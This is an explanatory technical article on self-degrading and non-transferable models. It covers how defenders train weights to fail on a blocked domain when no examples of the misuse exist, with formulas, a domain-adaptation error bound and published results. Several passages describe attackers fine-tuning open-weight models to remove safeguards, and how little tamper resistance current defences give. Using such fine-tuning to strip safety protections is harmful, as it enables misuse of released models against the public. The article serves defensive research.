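# Defining what a self-degrading model should block when no examples of the misuse exist

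## What a self-degrading model is and why its blocked domain is hard to define

A self-degrading model is a machine-learning model that its developer has deliberately made bad at certain tasks. It works normally on the data and tasks the developer permits, called the permitted domain. On a second set of data and tasks, called the blocked domain, it either performs badly from the start or loses ability when someone trains it further on such data.

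Developers usually build a self-degrading model because they intend to publish its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that a neural network acquires in training and that determine its outputs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. It gives good reasons to release weights: outside researchers can audit the model, organisations can run it on data that must stay on their premises, and people can adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. But while a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, it can never take them back, and it can no longer see who uses them or for what.

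*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the model's weights, which people now download more than 3 million times a month. Filters that screen prompts and answers offer little protection for such a model, because whoever runs it can switch them off. Any control meant to last after release therefore has to be built into the weights.

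Users can also change the weights, most commonly by fine-tuning. Training a network means giving it examples, computing a loss (a number that is large when the outputs are wrong) and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, but it starts from a trained model instead of random numbers and usually needs far fewer examples. The head start can be large. In an experiment in *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), an image classifier that started from random weights reached 62.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, after 20 passes through the data. A classifier already trained on a different set of images reached 84.8% after the same number of passes.

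Most fine-tuning is harmless, and it is much of the reason people want open weights. But people who want to misuse a model get the same head start. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, cite an earlier result in which fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

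### Task blocking

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which a Stanford group first circulated in 2022, proposed building resistance to harmful adaptation into the model itself. It called this problem task blocking. The attacker has a pretrained model, some data for a harmful task and several adaptation procedures, and will use whichever procedure works best. The defender wants to make that adaptation so difficult that the attacker would do as well to start from scratch, while keeping the model useful for its intended tasks. The proposal did not aim to make the harmful use impossible. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make the work onerous.

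Henderson and colleagues distinguished two costs. The first is data. Suppose the attacker has only $n$ examples and cannot cheaply get more. The advantage that the pretrained model gives is then

$$E^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in F} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in F} M(f(\theta^{r}, D_n))$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the pretrained model, $\theta^{r}$ for random weights, $D_n$ for the attacker's $n$ examples, $F$ for the procedures the attacker can try, and $M$ for a score on the harmful task. If fine-tuning the pretrained model on 50 examples gave 80% accuracy and training a random one on the same 50 gave 60%, the advantage would be 20 points. A defender has succeeded when it is zero or less.

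The second thing an attacker needs is computation. An attacker with plenty of data can eventually teach the task to a randomly initialized network, so the pretrained model saves them only time and hardware. This saving is the computation needed to reach a given score from random weights, minus the computation needed from the pretrained ones. Henderson and colleagues defined this measure, but their experiment measured only the data needed.

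Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attack during training. An inner loop starts from the current weights, attaches an output layer for the harmful task and fine-tunes for a few steps, as an attacker would. An outer loop measures how well the fine-tuned versions do the harmful task and changes the original weights so that fine-tuned versions do worse. MLAC also strengthens the simulated attack by adjusting that output layer and the learning rate. At every step, it lowers the loss on a desired task as well, since otherwise the network would unlearn everything.

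The researchers ran a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a very compact language model, on professional biographies labeled with each subject's profession and gender. Profession classification was the task to keep, and gender identification was the task to block. With the original text, even a random network passed 90% accuracy on gender after ten examples, presumably because the pronouns revealed it, so the researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". They then ran 50,000 steps of MLAC and attacked the resulting model with 50 fine-tuning trials, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and which layers were frozen. They repeated the whole search six times.

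At every amount of attacker data, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as well as a randomly initialised one did. An older technique, which removes information from the model without rehearsing the fine-tuning, had no visible effect. Rehearsing sixteen steps of fine-tuning was enough to keep the blocked model's performance near random, although the attacker could take up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model learned to identify professions from few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison favours the blocked model, because MLAC had trained it on professions throughout.

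The attacker's data in the experiment came from a held-back part of the same collection of biographies that the defender had trained on, which matters for a defender with no examples of the misuse. The individual texts were new to the model, but the kind of text and the question about it were not. Henderson and colleagues say they assume that the harmful use "is known and defined" and that the defender has data to approximate it. They left to future work whether the block carries over to new but related datasets. Yet their case for the approach rests partly on misuses that the creators of models had not foreseen. The experiment shows that a block can survive fine-tuning when the defender's data matches the attacker's almost exactly, but it doesn't measure how well the block holds when the match is worse.

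### The objective and the data it needs

The dependence on examples is already there in the simplest recipe for a self-degrading model, one with no rehearsal of fine-tuning. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, surveyed the methods of non-transferable learning (NTL), which keep accuracy on the permitted domain and lower it elsewhere, and found that nearly all are variants of one objective. In words, it is the loss on the permitted domain minus a weight times the loss on the blocked domain. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

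$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_B}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for an input $x$, $y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, and $D_P$ and $D_B$ are the permitted and blocked domains (called source and target in the literature). The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term is subtracted, so the total falls when the model gets blocked examples wrong. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no block. As $\lambda$ grows, training gives more weight to failure on the blocked domain relative to accuracy on the permitted domain.

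Subtracting the blocked loss without a cap is a problem, because that loss can grow indefinitely and outweigh the first term. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *Non-Transferable Learning*, therefore multiplied the blocked loss by 0.1 and capped the result at 1, which it reaches when the blocked loss is 10.

The recipe works well on small image models when real samples of both domains are available. Hong and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on only one of two photograph collections, CIFAR and STL, and it scored 88.2% on that collection and 65.7% on the other. The original NTL method reduced accuracy on the other collection to 9.9%, about what guessing would give, and reduced accuracy on the training collection only to 83.9%.

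The second term is an average over blocked examples. To compute it, the training program has to feed in an actual $x$, compare the output with an actual $y$ and work out how to change the weights. A description such as "nothing that helps with surveillance" cannot go into the formula. If the defender has no blocked examples, the term is empty and the objective reduces to ordinary training. The 65.7% in the example above shows how much ability ordinary training can carry over to data nobody intended. The defender therefore needs substitute data for $D_B$. The model learns to fail on that data, and whether it also fails on the real misuse depends on how similar the two are.

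Defenders may lack real examples of the misuse because the attacker's dataset is private or does not exist yet. Collecting examples can also be dangerous. Henderson and colleagues warn of the risks of gathering harmful material in one place and of the toll on the people who label it. Wang and colleagues treat the lack of examples as a separate case. Their target-specified NTL trains on samples of the blocked domain, while their source-only NTL has only permitted data and uses an image generator to make a stand-in for everything else. Most work on resisting fine-tuning assumes that the defender can get relevant data. Deng and colleagues assume that the defender can gather samples of the blocked domain, and Wang, Zhu and Wang assume that it has a dataset similar to the attacker's.

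The blocked domain is also hard to define because it can differ from the permitted one in its inputs or in its labels. In the benchmark of Hong and colleagues, the two domains share the same set of labels and differ in their images. In the biographies experiment, the permitted and blocked tasks use the same texts and differ only in whether the model predicts profession or gender. A defender who described the blocked domain there as a type of text would have blocked the permitted task too. So stand-in data may have to resemble the misuse in its inputs, its labels, or both, and the defender has to decide which before knowing what the misuse will be.

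### Failing as released and failing after fine-tuning

A model described as failing on blocked data may have been trained for either of two goals. NTL aims to make the model perform poorly on blocked data as released. Non-fine-tunable learning, a term from Deng and colleagues, aims to make it perform poorly even after an attacker has fine-tuned it on blocked data. NTL requires a high loss from $f_\theta$ on the blocked domain, while non-fine-tunable learning requires a high loss there from $\phi(f_\theta)$, for any fine-tuning procedure $\phi$ the attacker is likely to use. NTL is the special case in which $\phi$ leaves the model unchanged.

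A model can fail on a task as released and still recover almost fully after fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues trained an NTL model to fail on CIFAR-10, and it scored 10.3% as released. After 20 passes of fine-tuning over all its weights, it scored between 84.4% and 86.7%. This matched the unprotected model and beat the 62.7% from training a network from scratch, so the protection had no value by the standard of task blocking. Wang and colleagues had partly anticipated this problem. They worried that their objective might alter only the last part of the network, which a few labelled examples could repair, so they added a term that pushes the internal representations of the two domains apart.

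Later results vary more but are no more reassuring. In the benchmark by Hong and colleagues, where the attacker had a tenth of the training data and a different network, the original NTL method's accuracy on the blocked domain recovered to at most 37.8%, and in that run its accuracy on the permitted domain fell from 83.9% to 23.9%. Other methods recovered to more than 50% on the blocked domain. SOPHON, the only one of the five methods designed to resist fine-tuning, recovered the most, to 72.9%. For language models, according to Casper and colleagues, the best tamper resistance that outside testers have confirmed lasts several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

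Either goal can be tested on familiar or unfamiliar data. Deng and colleagues split the training set of each blocked collection in half, giving one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. The attacker's images were new to the defender but came from the same collection. A defender without examples of the misuse needs a stronger result, in which the attacker's data come from a different source. Which goal should meet that standard depends on whether the defender expects a user who only runs the model or one who is willing to train it.

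### Under-blocking and false triggering

A block can go wrong in two ways: under-blocking, where the model still works on data the defender meant to block, and false triggering, where it degrades on a permitted use. False triggering includes cases where a legitimate user's fine-tuning fails because the data look too much like the blocked kind. Henderson and colleagues left this problem for later. They checked that profession classification still worked, but not whether the model could still be adapted to other desired tasks.

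Wang and colleagues mention a company that trains a recommendation system on data from adults and wants it not to work for teenagers. Suppose the company has no data from teenagers, and the system's only input is a person's viewing history. The engineers first block only histories full of cartoons and exam revision. A sixteen-year-old who mostly watches gaming videos and pop concerts still gets good recommendations, which is under-blocking. When the engineers widen the block to cover gaming and concerts, the sixteen-year-old gets useless suggestions, but so does a thirty-year-old customer with the same tastes.

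If a teenager's history is identical to an adult's, the system can't tell them apart. With data from real teenagers, the engineers could at least see how large the overlap is and decide which error they would rather make. Without it, they can count how often the system fails on adult histories kept out of training, but not how often it works on teenage ones.

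## Choosing how to specify the blocked domain

A defender who has no examples of the misuse still has to choose what to train the model to fail on. The four main ways to choose require different data and tend to go wrong in different ways. One is to use a proxy dataset, made up of existing examples that the defender believes resemble the real misuse.

| What to block | What the defender needs | When it is reasonable | Likelier error |
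|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the permitted data | Permitted data and a way to generate other data from it | The model has one narrow job | False triggering when permitted inputs change |
| Whatever resembles a proxy dataset | Existing examples close to the expected misuse | The defender knows the kind of misuse but lacks the attacker's data | Under-blocking when the misuse looks different |
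| One labelled task on certain inputs | Those inputs, with correct answers for the task | The same inputs have legitimate uses | Under-blocking of other harmful tasks on those inputs |
| Every task on certain inputs | Those inputs, without answers | Nobody has a legitimate use for the model on those inputs | False triggering on harmless tasks |

Each choice involves a judgement about which uses are harmful. Henderson and colleagues leave that judgement to the model's creator, and warn that it can reflect the creator's biases. They suggest that creators play the attacker, as security teams do, and work out which uses they want to prevent. Creators can start with the uses that licences already restrict. OpenRAIL, a licence for AI models, restricts uses such as defamation, disinformation and medical advice. Such restrictions can be contestable, since a clinic might have good reason to use a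 model for medical advice. A licensor can grant the clinic an exception, but a block in the weights applies to everyone who downloads the model.

A very precise specification can also cover too little. Henderson and colleagues describe a 2020 US export rule on software that analyses geographic imagery automatically. The rule covers only software that meets four conditions, including a graphical interface for identifying objects and a particular kind of neural network trained to detect them. It doesn't cover general-purpose models, yet someone has since shown how to adapt CLIP, a general model of images and text, to satellite images using only open-source software. A self-degrading model with an equally narrow blocked domain would also under-block.

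### Blocking everything except the permitted data

Source-only NTL, which trains on permitted data and a generated stand-in for everything else, requires the least from the defender. The owner doesn't need to predict how someone might misuse the model, because any use outside the permitted data counts as unauthorised. Wang and colleagues designed the method partly to protect intellectual property. Earlier schemes encrypted a model's weights so that only people with a secret key could run it, but anyone with the key, even a leaked one, could then use the model on any data. Source-only NTL restricts which data the model can be used on instead of who can use it.

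Blocking everything outside the permitted data suits a classifier with a single purpose. Suppose a manufacturer trains a network to sort photographs of its own machine parts into ten types. The training photographs cover nearly everything the network is for, and nobody loses a legitimate use if it fails on faces or handwriting. The main danger is that the permitted inputs change. If the factory installs new lighting, its photographs may come to resemble the data on which the network learned to fail.

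Even here, the defender can't train on everything outside the permitted domain. Wang and colleagues instead generate images at various distances and in various directions from the permitted ones, and expect the model to fail on other data that resemble the generated images.

A general language model has no comparably small permitted domain. People use it to translate, summarise, write code and explain chemistry, and they will adapt it to tasks its developer never considered. Any collection of permitted text covers a small part of these uses, so a model that failed on everything outside the collection would lose much of the value that led the developer to publish it. Harmful and legitimate requests also draw on many of the same abilities. For example, a model needs grammar, general knowledge and reasoning to write either a phishing email or a business letter.

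A company may deploy a language model for a single purpose, such as answering questions about documentation or helping with programming. The model needs a general understanding of language, but it doesn't need to write poetry or answer physics questions. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained models from three families to answer only relevant queries and refuse the rest, which they call scoping. When they had diverse examples of irrelevant queries, ordinary fine-tuning on examples of the desired behaviour worked best. When the examples were less diverse, Circuit Breakers, a technique that disrupts a model's internal representations of unwanted requests, did quite well.

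Specifying the blocked domain as "everything else" can work for a language model with a narrow job, but it still requires sample queries from outside that job, and their variety affects which method works best. Scoping also aims to make the model refuse, which is a weaker goal than making it unable to help, because an attacker who holds the weights can try to train the refusals away.

### Blocking what resembles a proxy dataset

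For a general model, the defender usually has to name particular harms and find data that represent them. For example, the defender might expect someone to fine-tune a language model to write scam messages, without knowing which messages, in what language or about which bank. Existing scam messages could then serve as the proxy. For image models, Deng and colleagues likewise have the defender choose the blocked domain from well-recognised unethical applications.

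A proxy dataset is reasonable when the defender can say how the real data will resemble it. If the attacker needs the model to imitate a bank's tone and create urgency, scam messages about other banks may share those features. Those messages may have much less in common with a romance scam that unfolds over months of friendly conversation, even though both are fraud. The defender also has to check what else resembles the proxy, because a real bank's fraud warnings may use the same vocabulary and urgent tone.

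### Blocking one task or every task

The defender must also decide whether the training data need labels, meaning the correct answers for the task to be blocked. Hong and colleagues tabulate eleven methods for models that should not transfer. Eight use labelled samples from the blocked domain, and nine assume that the permitted and blocked domains share the same classes. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's question can't easily meet either condition.

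Some of the methods in the table don't need labels. MAP uses the model's own predictions in place of the correct answers. UNTL pushes the network's internal representations of the two domains apart, which requires knowing only which domain each input comes from.

SOPHON, Deng and colleagues' method for resisting fine-tuning, allows a clear comparison because it has two alternative losses for classifiers that define the desired failure differently. Both replace the ordinary cross-entropy loss, whose gradient (the signal used to update the weights) grows as the model gets worse, so maximising it can make training unstable. The gradients of the two replacements shrink as the model reaches the desired failure.

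The first, inverse cross-entropy, penalises the model for giving probability to the correct answer:

$$L_{\text{ICE}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C} y_{ij}\,\log\left(1-\hat{y}_{ij}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of blocked inputs and $C$ the number of classes. The model gives class $j$ the probability $\hat{y}_{ij}$ for input $i$, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if that class is correct and 0 otherwise, so only the correct class contributes to the sum. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the loss for that input is $-\log(0.1)$, or about 2.30. At a probability of 0.1 the loss is about 0.11, and at a probability of 0 it is 0. The program can't compute the loss without knowing which class is correct.

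The alternative measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between a uniform distribution and the model's output:

$$L_{\text{KLU}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \frac{1}{C}\,\log\left(C\,\hat{y}_{ij}\right)$$

This formula contains no $y$. The loss is zero when the model gives every class probability $1/C$, in which case its output reveals nothing about the answer. With ten classes, a model that puts 0.9 on one class and divides the rest equally has a loss of about 1.76, whether that class is right or wrong.

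Deng and colleagues illustrate the difference with photographs of faces. Suppose a defender wants to stop a model from classifying people by race. Inverse cross-entropy with race labels suppresses that task and can leave the model able to identify gender, so a defender who expects legitimate uses of face photographs would prefer it. Divergence from the uniform distribution needs only the photographs, without labels, but Deng and colleagues say it suppresses every classification task on them, including gender identification. A defender would prefer this method if they can't predict which personal trait an attacker will try to infer and don't need the model to classify faces at all.

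The face example is only an illustration, because the experiments that Deng and colleagues ran on face photographs blocked image generation, not classification by race. The unlabelled loss also may not suppress every task. It acts on the model's output probabilities, so, as with NTL, the layers beneath may keep information about gender or age that an attacker can recover with a new output layer.

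SOPHON still needs labels even with the unlabelled loss. It simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, and a simulated attacker who is learning to classify needs labelled examples. Hong and colleagues list SOPHON as using labelled data from the blocked domain, whichever loss it uses. A defender who has only inputs would have to invent a task for the simulation, and the real attacker may choose a different one.

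The labelled loss has a weakness when there are only two classes. A model that gives the correct class zero probability is wrong every time, so an attacker can swap the two answers and get a perfect classifier. Henderson and colleagues ran into this problem when maximising the loss on their blocked task. Before scoring the simulated attacker, they applied the best simple linear correction to its outputs, so that reversed answers no longer counted as failure. Uniform outputs avoid the problem because they favour neither class, so swapping the answers changes nothing.

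### Why the defender has to assume something about unseen data

Whichever specification the defender chooses, they train the model on stand-in data that differs from the attacker's data. Two models could perform equally well on permitted data and equally badly on the stand-in data, while one fails on the attacker's data and the other performs well on it. The defender can't distinguish these models with any accuracy measurement available to them. To conclude that the block will hold, the defender needs an assumption that connects the stand-in data to the real misuse.

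Domain adaptation addresses the reverse problem of making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might guarantee success: the inputs in the two domains are similar, some single model has low error on both, and each input has the same correct answer in both. It proves that if either of the first two assumptions fails, the remaining two aren't enough. The result holds for any learning algorithm that has no labelled examples from the new domain.

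The two quantities in their theorems, the similarity of the inputs and the error of the best shared model, also determine what a defender can guarantee. The theorems are about guaranteeing success, though, so they don't directly prove anything about guaranteeing failure.

### A lower bound on the error

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) shows that a classifier's error in a new domain is at most the sum of its error in the old domain, a measure of the difference between the domains, and the lowest combined error that any one model reaches on both. Ben-David and colleagues wanted the new error to be small, but a defender who wants it to be large can reverse their argument to get a minimum for it.

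Let $S$ be the stand-in data and $R$ the real misuse data. A model $h$ gives wrong answers on a share $\epsilon_S(h)$ of the inputs in $S$ and a share $\epsilon_R(h)$ of those in $R$. Two models $h$ and $h'$ give different answers on a share $\epsilon_S(h,h')$ of the inputs in $S$ and a share $\epsilon_R(h,h')$ of those in $R$.

The argument uses the triangle inequality. If model A disagrees with model B on 10% of inputs, and B disagrees with C on 20%, then A and C can disagree on at most 30%, because wherever A matches B and B matches C, A matches C. The same bound holds if one of the three is the list of correct answers instead of a model.

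The difference between the domains also needs a precise meaning. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define the discrepancy as

$$\text{disc}(S,R) = \max_{h,h'\in H}\left|\epsilon_S(h,h')-\epsilon_R(h,h')\right|$$

where $H$ is the set of models under consideration. To find it, one looks for the two models whose rate of disagreement changes most between the stand-in and the real data. If some pair disagrees on 40% of stand-in inputs and 15% of real ones, and no other pair shows a bigger change, the discrepancy is 0.25. For classification this equals the measure in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues. They had rejected a more general distance, which compares the two distributions over every possible set of inputs, because nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples and because it counts differences that no model in $H$ could respond to.

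Now pick any other model $h^*$ from $H$ to serve as a bridge between the two domains. Three inequalities follow:

$$\epsilon_R(h) \ge \epsilon_R(h,h^*) - \epsilon_R(h^*)$$

$$\epsilon_R(h,h^*) \ge \epsilon_S(h,h^*) - \text{disc}(S,R)$$

$$\epsilon_S(h,h^*) \ge \epsilon_S(h) - \epsilon_S(h^*)$$

The top line applies the triangle inequality on the real data: if $h$ often disagrees with $h^*$, and $h^*$ is usually right, then $h$ must often be wrong. The middle line moves the comparison to the stand-in data, at a cost of no more than the discrepancy. The bottom line applies the triangle inequality again, this time on the stand-in data. Putting them together gives

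$$\epsilon_R(h) \ge \epsilon_S(h) - \text{disc}(S,R) - \left[\epsilon_S(h^*)+\epsilon_R(h^*)\right]$$

This holds for every possible bridge, so the defender can use the one with the smallest combined error. Call that smallest value $\lambda$, the joint error. Then

$$\epsilon_R(h) \ge \epsilon_S(h) - \text{disc}(S,R) - \lambda$$

Suppose a classifier with ten classes gets 10% of the stand-in examples right, which is what guessing would give. Its error there is 0.90. Suppose also that the discrepancy is 0.25, and that the best shared model is wrong on 2% of the stand-in data and 3% of the real data, for a joint error of 0.05. The error on the real data is then at least

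$$0.90 - 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.60$$

The classifier may therefore still reach 40% accuracy on the real misuse, four times the rate of guessing, even though it failed completely on the stand-in. Its accuracy may also be much lower, since the bound gives only the minimum error. If the discrepancy were 0.60, the minimum error would fall to 0.25 and accuracy could be as high as 75%.

With two classes the guarantee is weaker, because guessing gets half the answers right. The same discrepancy and joint error would give a minimum error rate of $0.50-0.25-0.05=0.20$ on the real data, so the model could be up to 80% accurate there. The defender could raise this minimum by training the model to be wrong on every stand-in example, but an attacker could then reverse its answers.

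### The limits of the bound

A defender without real data can't calculate the bound. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate such a divergence by training a classifier to tell samples from the two domains apart. The fewer mistakes it makes, the further apart the domains are. This requires inputs from both domains, but not correct answers for either. The joint error can't be estimated without labelled data, as Feng and Tian (2024) point out in *Lecture 2* of their course on the statistics of transfer learning. In the worked example, the defender could measure the 0.90 but would have to assume the 0.25 and the 0.05.

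A handful of real inputs wouldn't be enough to give a useful guarantee for a large network. The theorem of Ben-David and colleagues includes an allowance for sampling error, which grows with the VC dimension of the set of models. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the models can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 10,000 inputs from each domain, the allowance at 95% confidence is about 5.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing in this case.

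The true discrepancy can also be close to 1 when the models are flexible. If $H$ contains two models that agree on all the real data and disagree on all the stand-in data, the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is useless. NTL depends on a network's ability to treat similar-looking domains differently, and a network that can separate permitted images from blocked ones may well be able to separate stand-in images from real ones. A defender can restrict $H$ to models that training is likely to produce, but then has to justify the restriction.

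The joint error is small only if the stand-in task and the real task are alike. Suppose the defender's stand-in is a set of face photographs labeled by gender, and the attacker wants to use the same photographs to tell whether each person is over forty. The inputs are identical, so the discrepancy is zero. But if both labels are coded 0 or 1 and they match on half the photographs, any single set of answers will have a joint error of at least 0.50. A model that guesses at gender has an error of 0.50, so the lower bound on its error for age is at most $0.50-0-0.50=0$. The model's failure to identify gender therefore doesn't guarantee that it will fail to identify age.

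The bound is also harder to apply to language models, because the argument for it requires a measure of error that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The share of wrong answers meets both conditions, but a language model's usual training loss doesn't, and a score for how harmful its answers are generally doesn't either. For these models, a defender can use the bound to identify what they have to justify, but can't calculate a value for it.

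Finally, the bound depends on the error of a particular model. It still holds after an attacker fine-tunes the model, provided the new model belongs to $H$, but the defender would have to recalculate it using the new model's error on the stand-in data, which may be much lower. In the ten-class example, if fine-tuning on real examples reduced the stand-in error from 0.90 to 0.30, the guaranteed error would fall from 0.60 to zero. To guarantee more, the defender would need to know how the model learns from the attacker's data as well as how it performs on that data before training.

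## Generating out-of-domain images from permitted data

A defender who has only the permitted data and wants to block everything else can generate examples of what to block. Wang and colleagues showed how to do this for images with source-only NTL, first circulated in 2021 and published at a conference in 2022. They train an image generator on the permitted images, adjust it so that its output differs from them, and use the resulting images as the blocked domain.

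### Training a generator on the permitted images

The generator is part of a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. It turns random numbers into an image. The other network, the discriminator, scores both real and generated images. The discriminator's loss is low when real images score close to 1 and generated ones close to 0, while the generator's loss is low when generated images score close to 1. After enough rounds of training, the generated images look much like the real ones.

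A basic generator of this kind doesn't let its user control what appears in the image. Wang and colleagues needed that control because the NTL objective compares the classifier's output for every blocked image with a correct answer. Their generator therefore receives a class label along with the random numbers, so that the label "7" should produce a picture of a seven. Their discriminator has a second output that learns from the real images to predict the class. An extra training step picks labels uniformly at random and updates both networks so that the predicted class matches the label the generator received.

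At this stage the generator only makes more permitted data, so a classifier trained to fail on these images would fail on the permitted domain too.

### Moving the images a set distance away

To control how far the images move, the method uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares two collections of points by looking at how similar the points are within each collection and across the two. For collections $P$ and $Q$ it is

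$$\text{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}\big[k(z,z')\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}\big[k(z,z')\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}\big[k(z,z')\big]$$

$$k(z,z')=e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}$$

The function $k$ scores how similar two points are. It equals 1 when they coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first and last terms average this score over pairs from the same collection, and the middle term averages it over pairs with one point from each collection. If the two collections have the same distribution, the terms cancel and the MMD is 0.

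Suppose each image is a single number, with every permitted image at 0 and every generated image at 0.5. Pairs from the same collection score 1, and pairs from different collections score $e^{-0.25}$, or about 0.78. The MMD is then $1-2(0.78)+1=0.44$. If the generated images are at 2 instead, pairs from different collections score 0.02, and the MMD rises to 1.96, close to its maximum of 2.

In the real method, the points are representations, lists of numbers that the discriminator's inner layers compute from each image. Wang and colleagues also combine five versions of $k$, whose widths depend on how spread out the images in each batch are. A distance of 0.3 therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed visible difference, and it may not mean the same thing for different collections.

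They then hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the generator to minimise the augmentation loss:

$$L_{\text{aug}} = -\min\Big\{d,\ \text{MMD}\big(D_z(x),\,D_z(G(\epsilon,y))\big)\Big\} + \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\text{CE}\big(D_m(G(\epsilon,y)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a permitted image and $G(\epsilon,y)$ is the image that the generator makes from random numbers $\epsilon$ and label $y$. $D_z$ is the discriminator's representation of an image, $D_m$ is its prediction of the image's class, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. The defender chooses the distance $d$.

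The first term lowers the loss as the generated images move away, but only up to the distance $d$. The second term raises the loss when the discriminator can no longer recognise the class. For example, with $d=0.3$, an MMD of 0.2 and a cross-entropy of 0.05, the loss is $-0.2+0.05=-0.15$. Increasing the MMD to 0.3 with the same cross-entropy lowers the loss to $-0.25$. If the MMD rose to 0.6 and the images became harder to recognise, raising the cross-entropy to 0.40, the loss would be $-0.3+0.40=0.10$, which is higher than the initial $-0.15$.

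Without the second term, the generator could reach any distance by turning digits into meaningless patterns. The defender wants the classifier to fail on a clear seven in an unfamiliar style, but a classifier that fails on meaningless patterns may still classify that seven correctly.

### Varying the direction

Gradient descent moves the generated images along whichever route increases the MMD fastest. If the defender changed only $d$, the nearer and farther images might all lie along the same route. The classifier could then learn to fail on images changed in that way but keep working on images that differ from the permitted ones in other ways.

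To get different routes, Wang and colleagues make several copies of the trained network and limit which layers can change in each. They divide the generator into as many equal parts as they want directions. In the first copy they freeze the first part, in the second copy the first two parts, and so on, so that each copy has to reach the required distance by changing a different set of layers. (Taken literally, this would freeze the whole generator in the last copy and leave nothing to adjust, so the code presumably counts the parts differently.)

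The directions depend on how the generator is built. The defender doesn't choose them to resemble any particular misuse, and a few of them may not cover the ways real images vary.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used five distances, from 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and four directions, which makes twenty sets of generated images. They used 8,000 images each for the permitted and blocked domains, so each set supplied 400 if all twenty contributed equally.

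### Training the classifier to fail on them

From here the defender proceeds as if the generated images were real samples of the blocked domain. The complete objective is

$$L = L_P-\min\big(1,\ 0.1\,L_B\,L_{\text{dis}}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{dis}}=\min\big(1,\ 0.1\,\text{MMD}(\Phi(x_P),\Phi(x_B))\big)$$

where $L_P$ and $L_B$ are the classifier's losses on permitted images $x_P$ and blocked images $x_B$, and $\Phi$ is its internal representation of an image. The MMD now has a second use. In the generator it set how far the stand-in images should be from the permitted ones. Here it measures how differently the classifier represents the two, and training increases it. Because $L_{\text{dis}}$ multiplies the blocked loss, wrong answers on blocked images lower the total very little as long as the classifier represents both domains in the same way.

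### Results on five collections of digits

Wang and colleagues tested the method on five collections of digit images, which share the same ten classes but look different. MNIST contains handwritten digits, USPS contains digits scanned from envelopes, and SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View. MNIST-M places the MNIST digits on varied backgrounds, and SYN-D contains synthetic digits on noisy, complex backgrounds. The classifier was VGG-11, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They tested it on 1,000 images from each collection and averaged the results of three runs.

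Source-only NTL used one classifier per permitted collection. Each classifier had to keep working on that collection and fail on the other four, which neither it nor the generator had seen. Target-specified NTL used a separate classifier for every pairing of a permitted collection with a blocked one, trained on real samples of both. This task was easier because each classifier had to fail on only one collection, which it had seen in training.

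The table gives the average drop in accuracy relative to an ordinary classifier and the highest accuracy remaining on any blocked collection. Guessing would give 10%.

| Permitted collection | Average drop, target-specified | Average drop, source-only | Highest remaining accuracy, target-specified | Highest remaining accuracy, source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.2% | 72.3% | 14.5% (USPS) | 20.8% (SVHN) |
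| USPS | 80.2% | 82.6% | 9.8% (MNIST-M) | 10.1% (MNIST-M) |
| SVHN | 78.4% | 78.6% | 14.2% (USPS) | 12.7% (SYN-D) |
| MNIST-M | 79.8% | 81.4% | 19.1% (SVHN) | 20.1% (SYN-D) |
| SYN-D | 81.6% | 61.1% | 12.5% (MNIST-M) | 39.2% (MNIST) |

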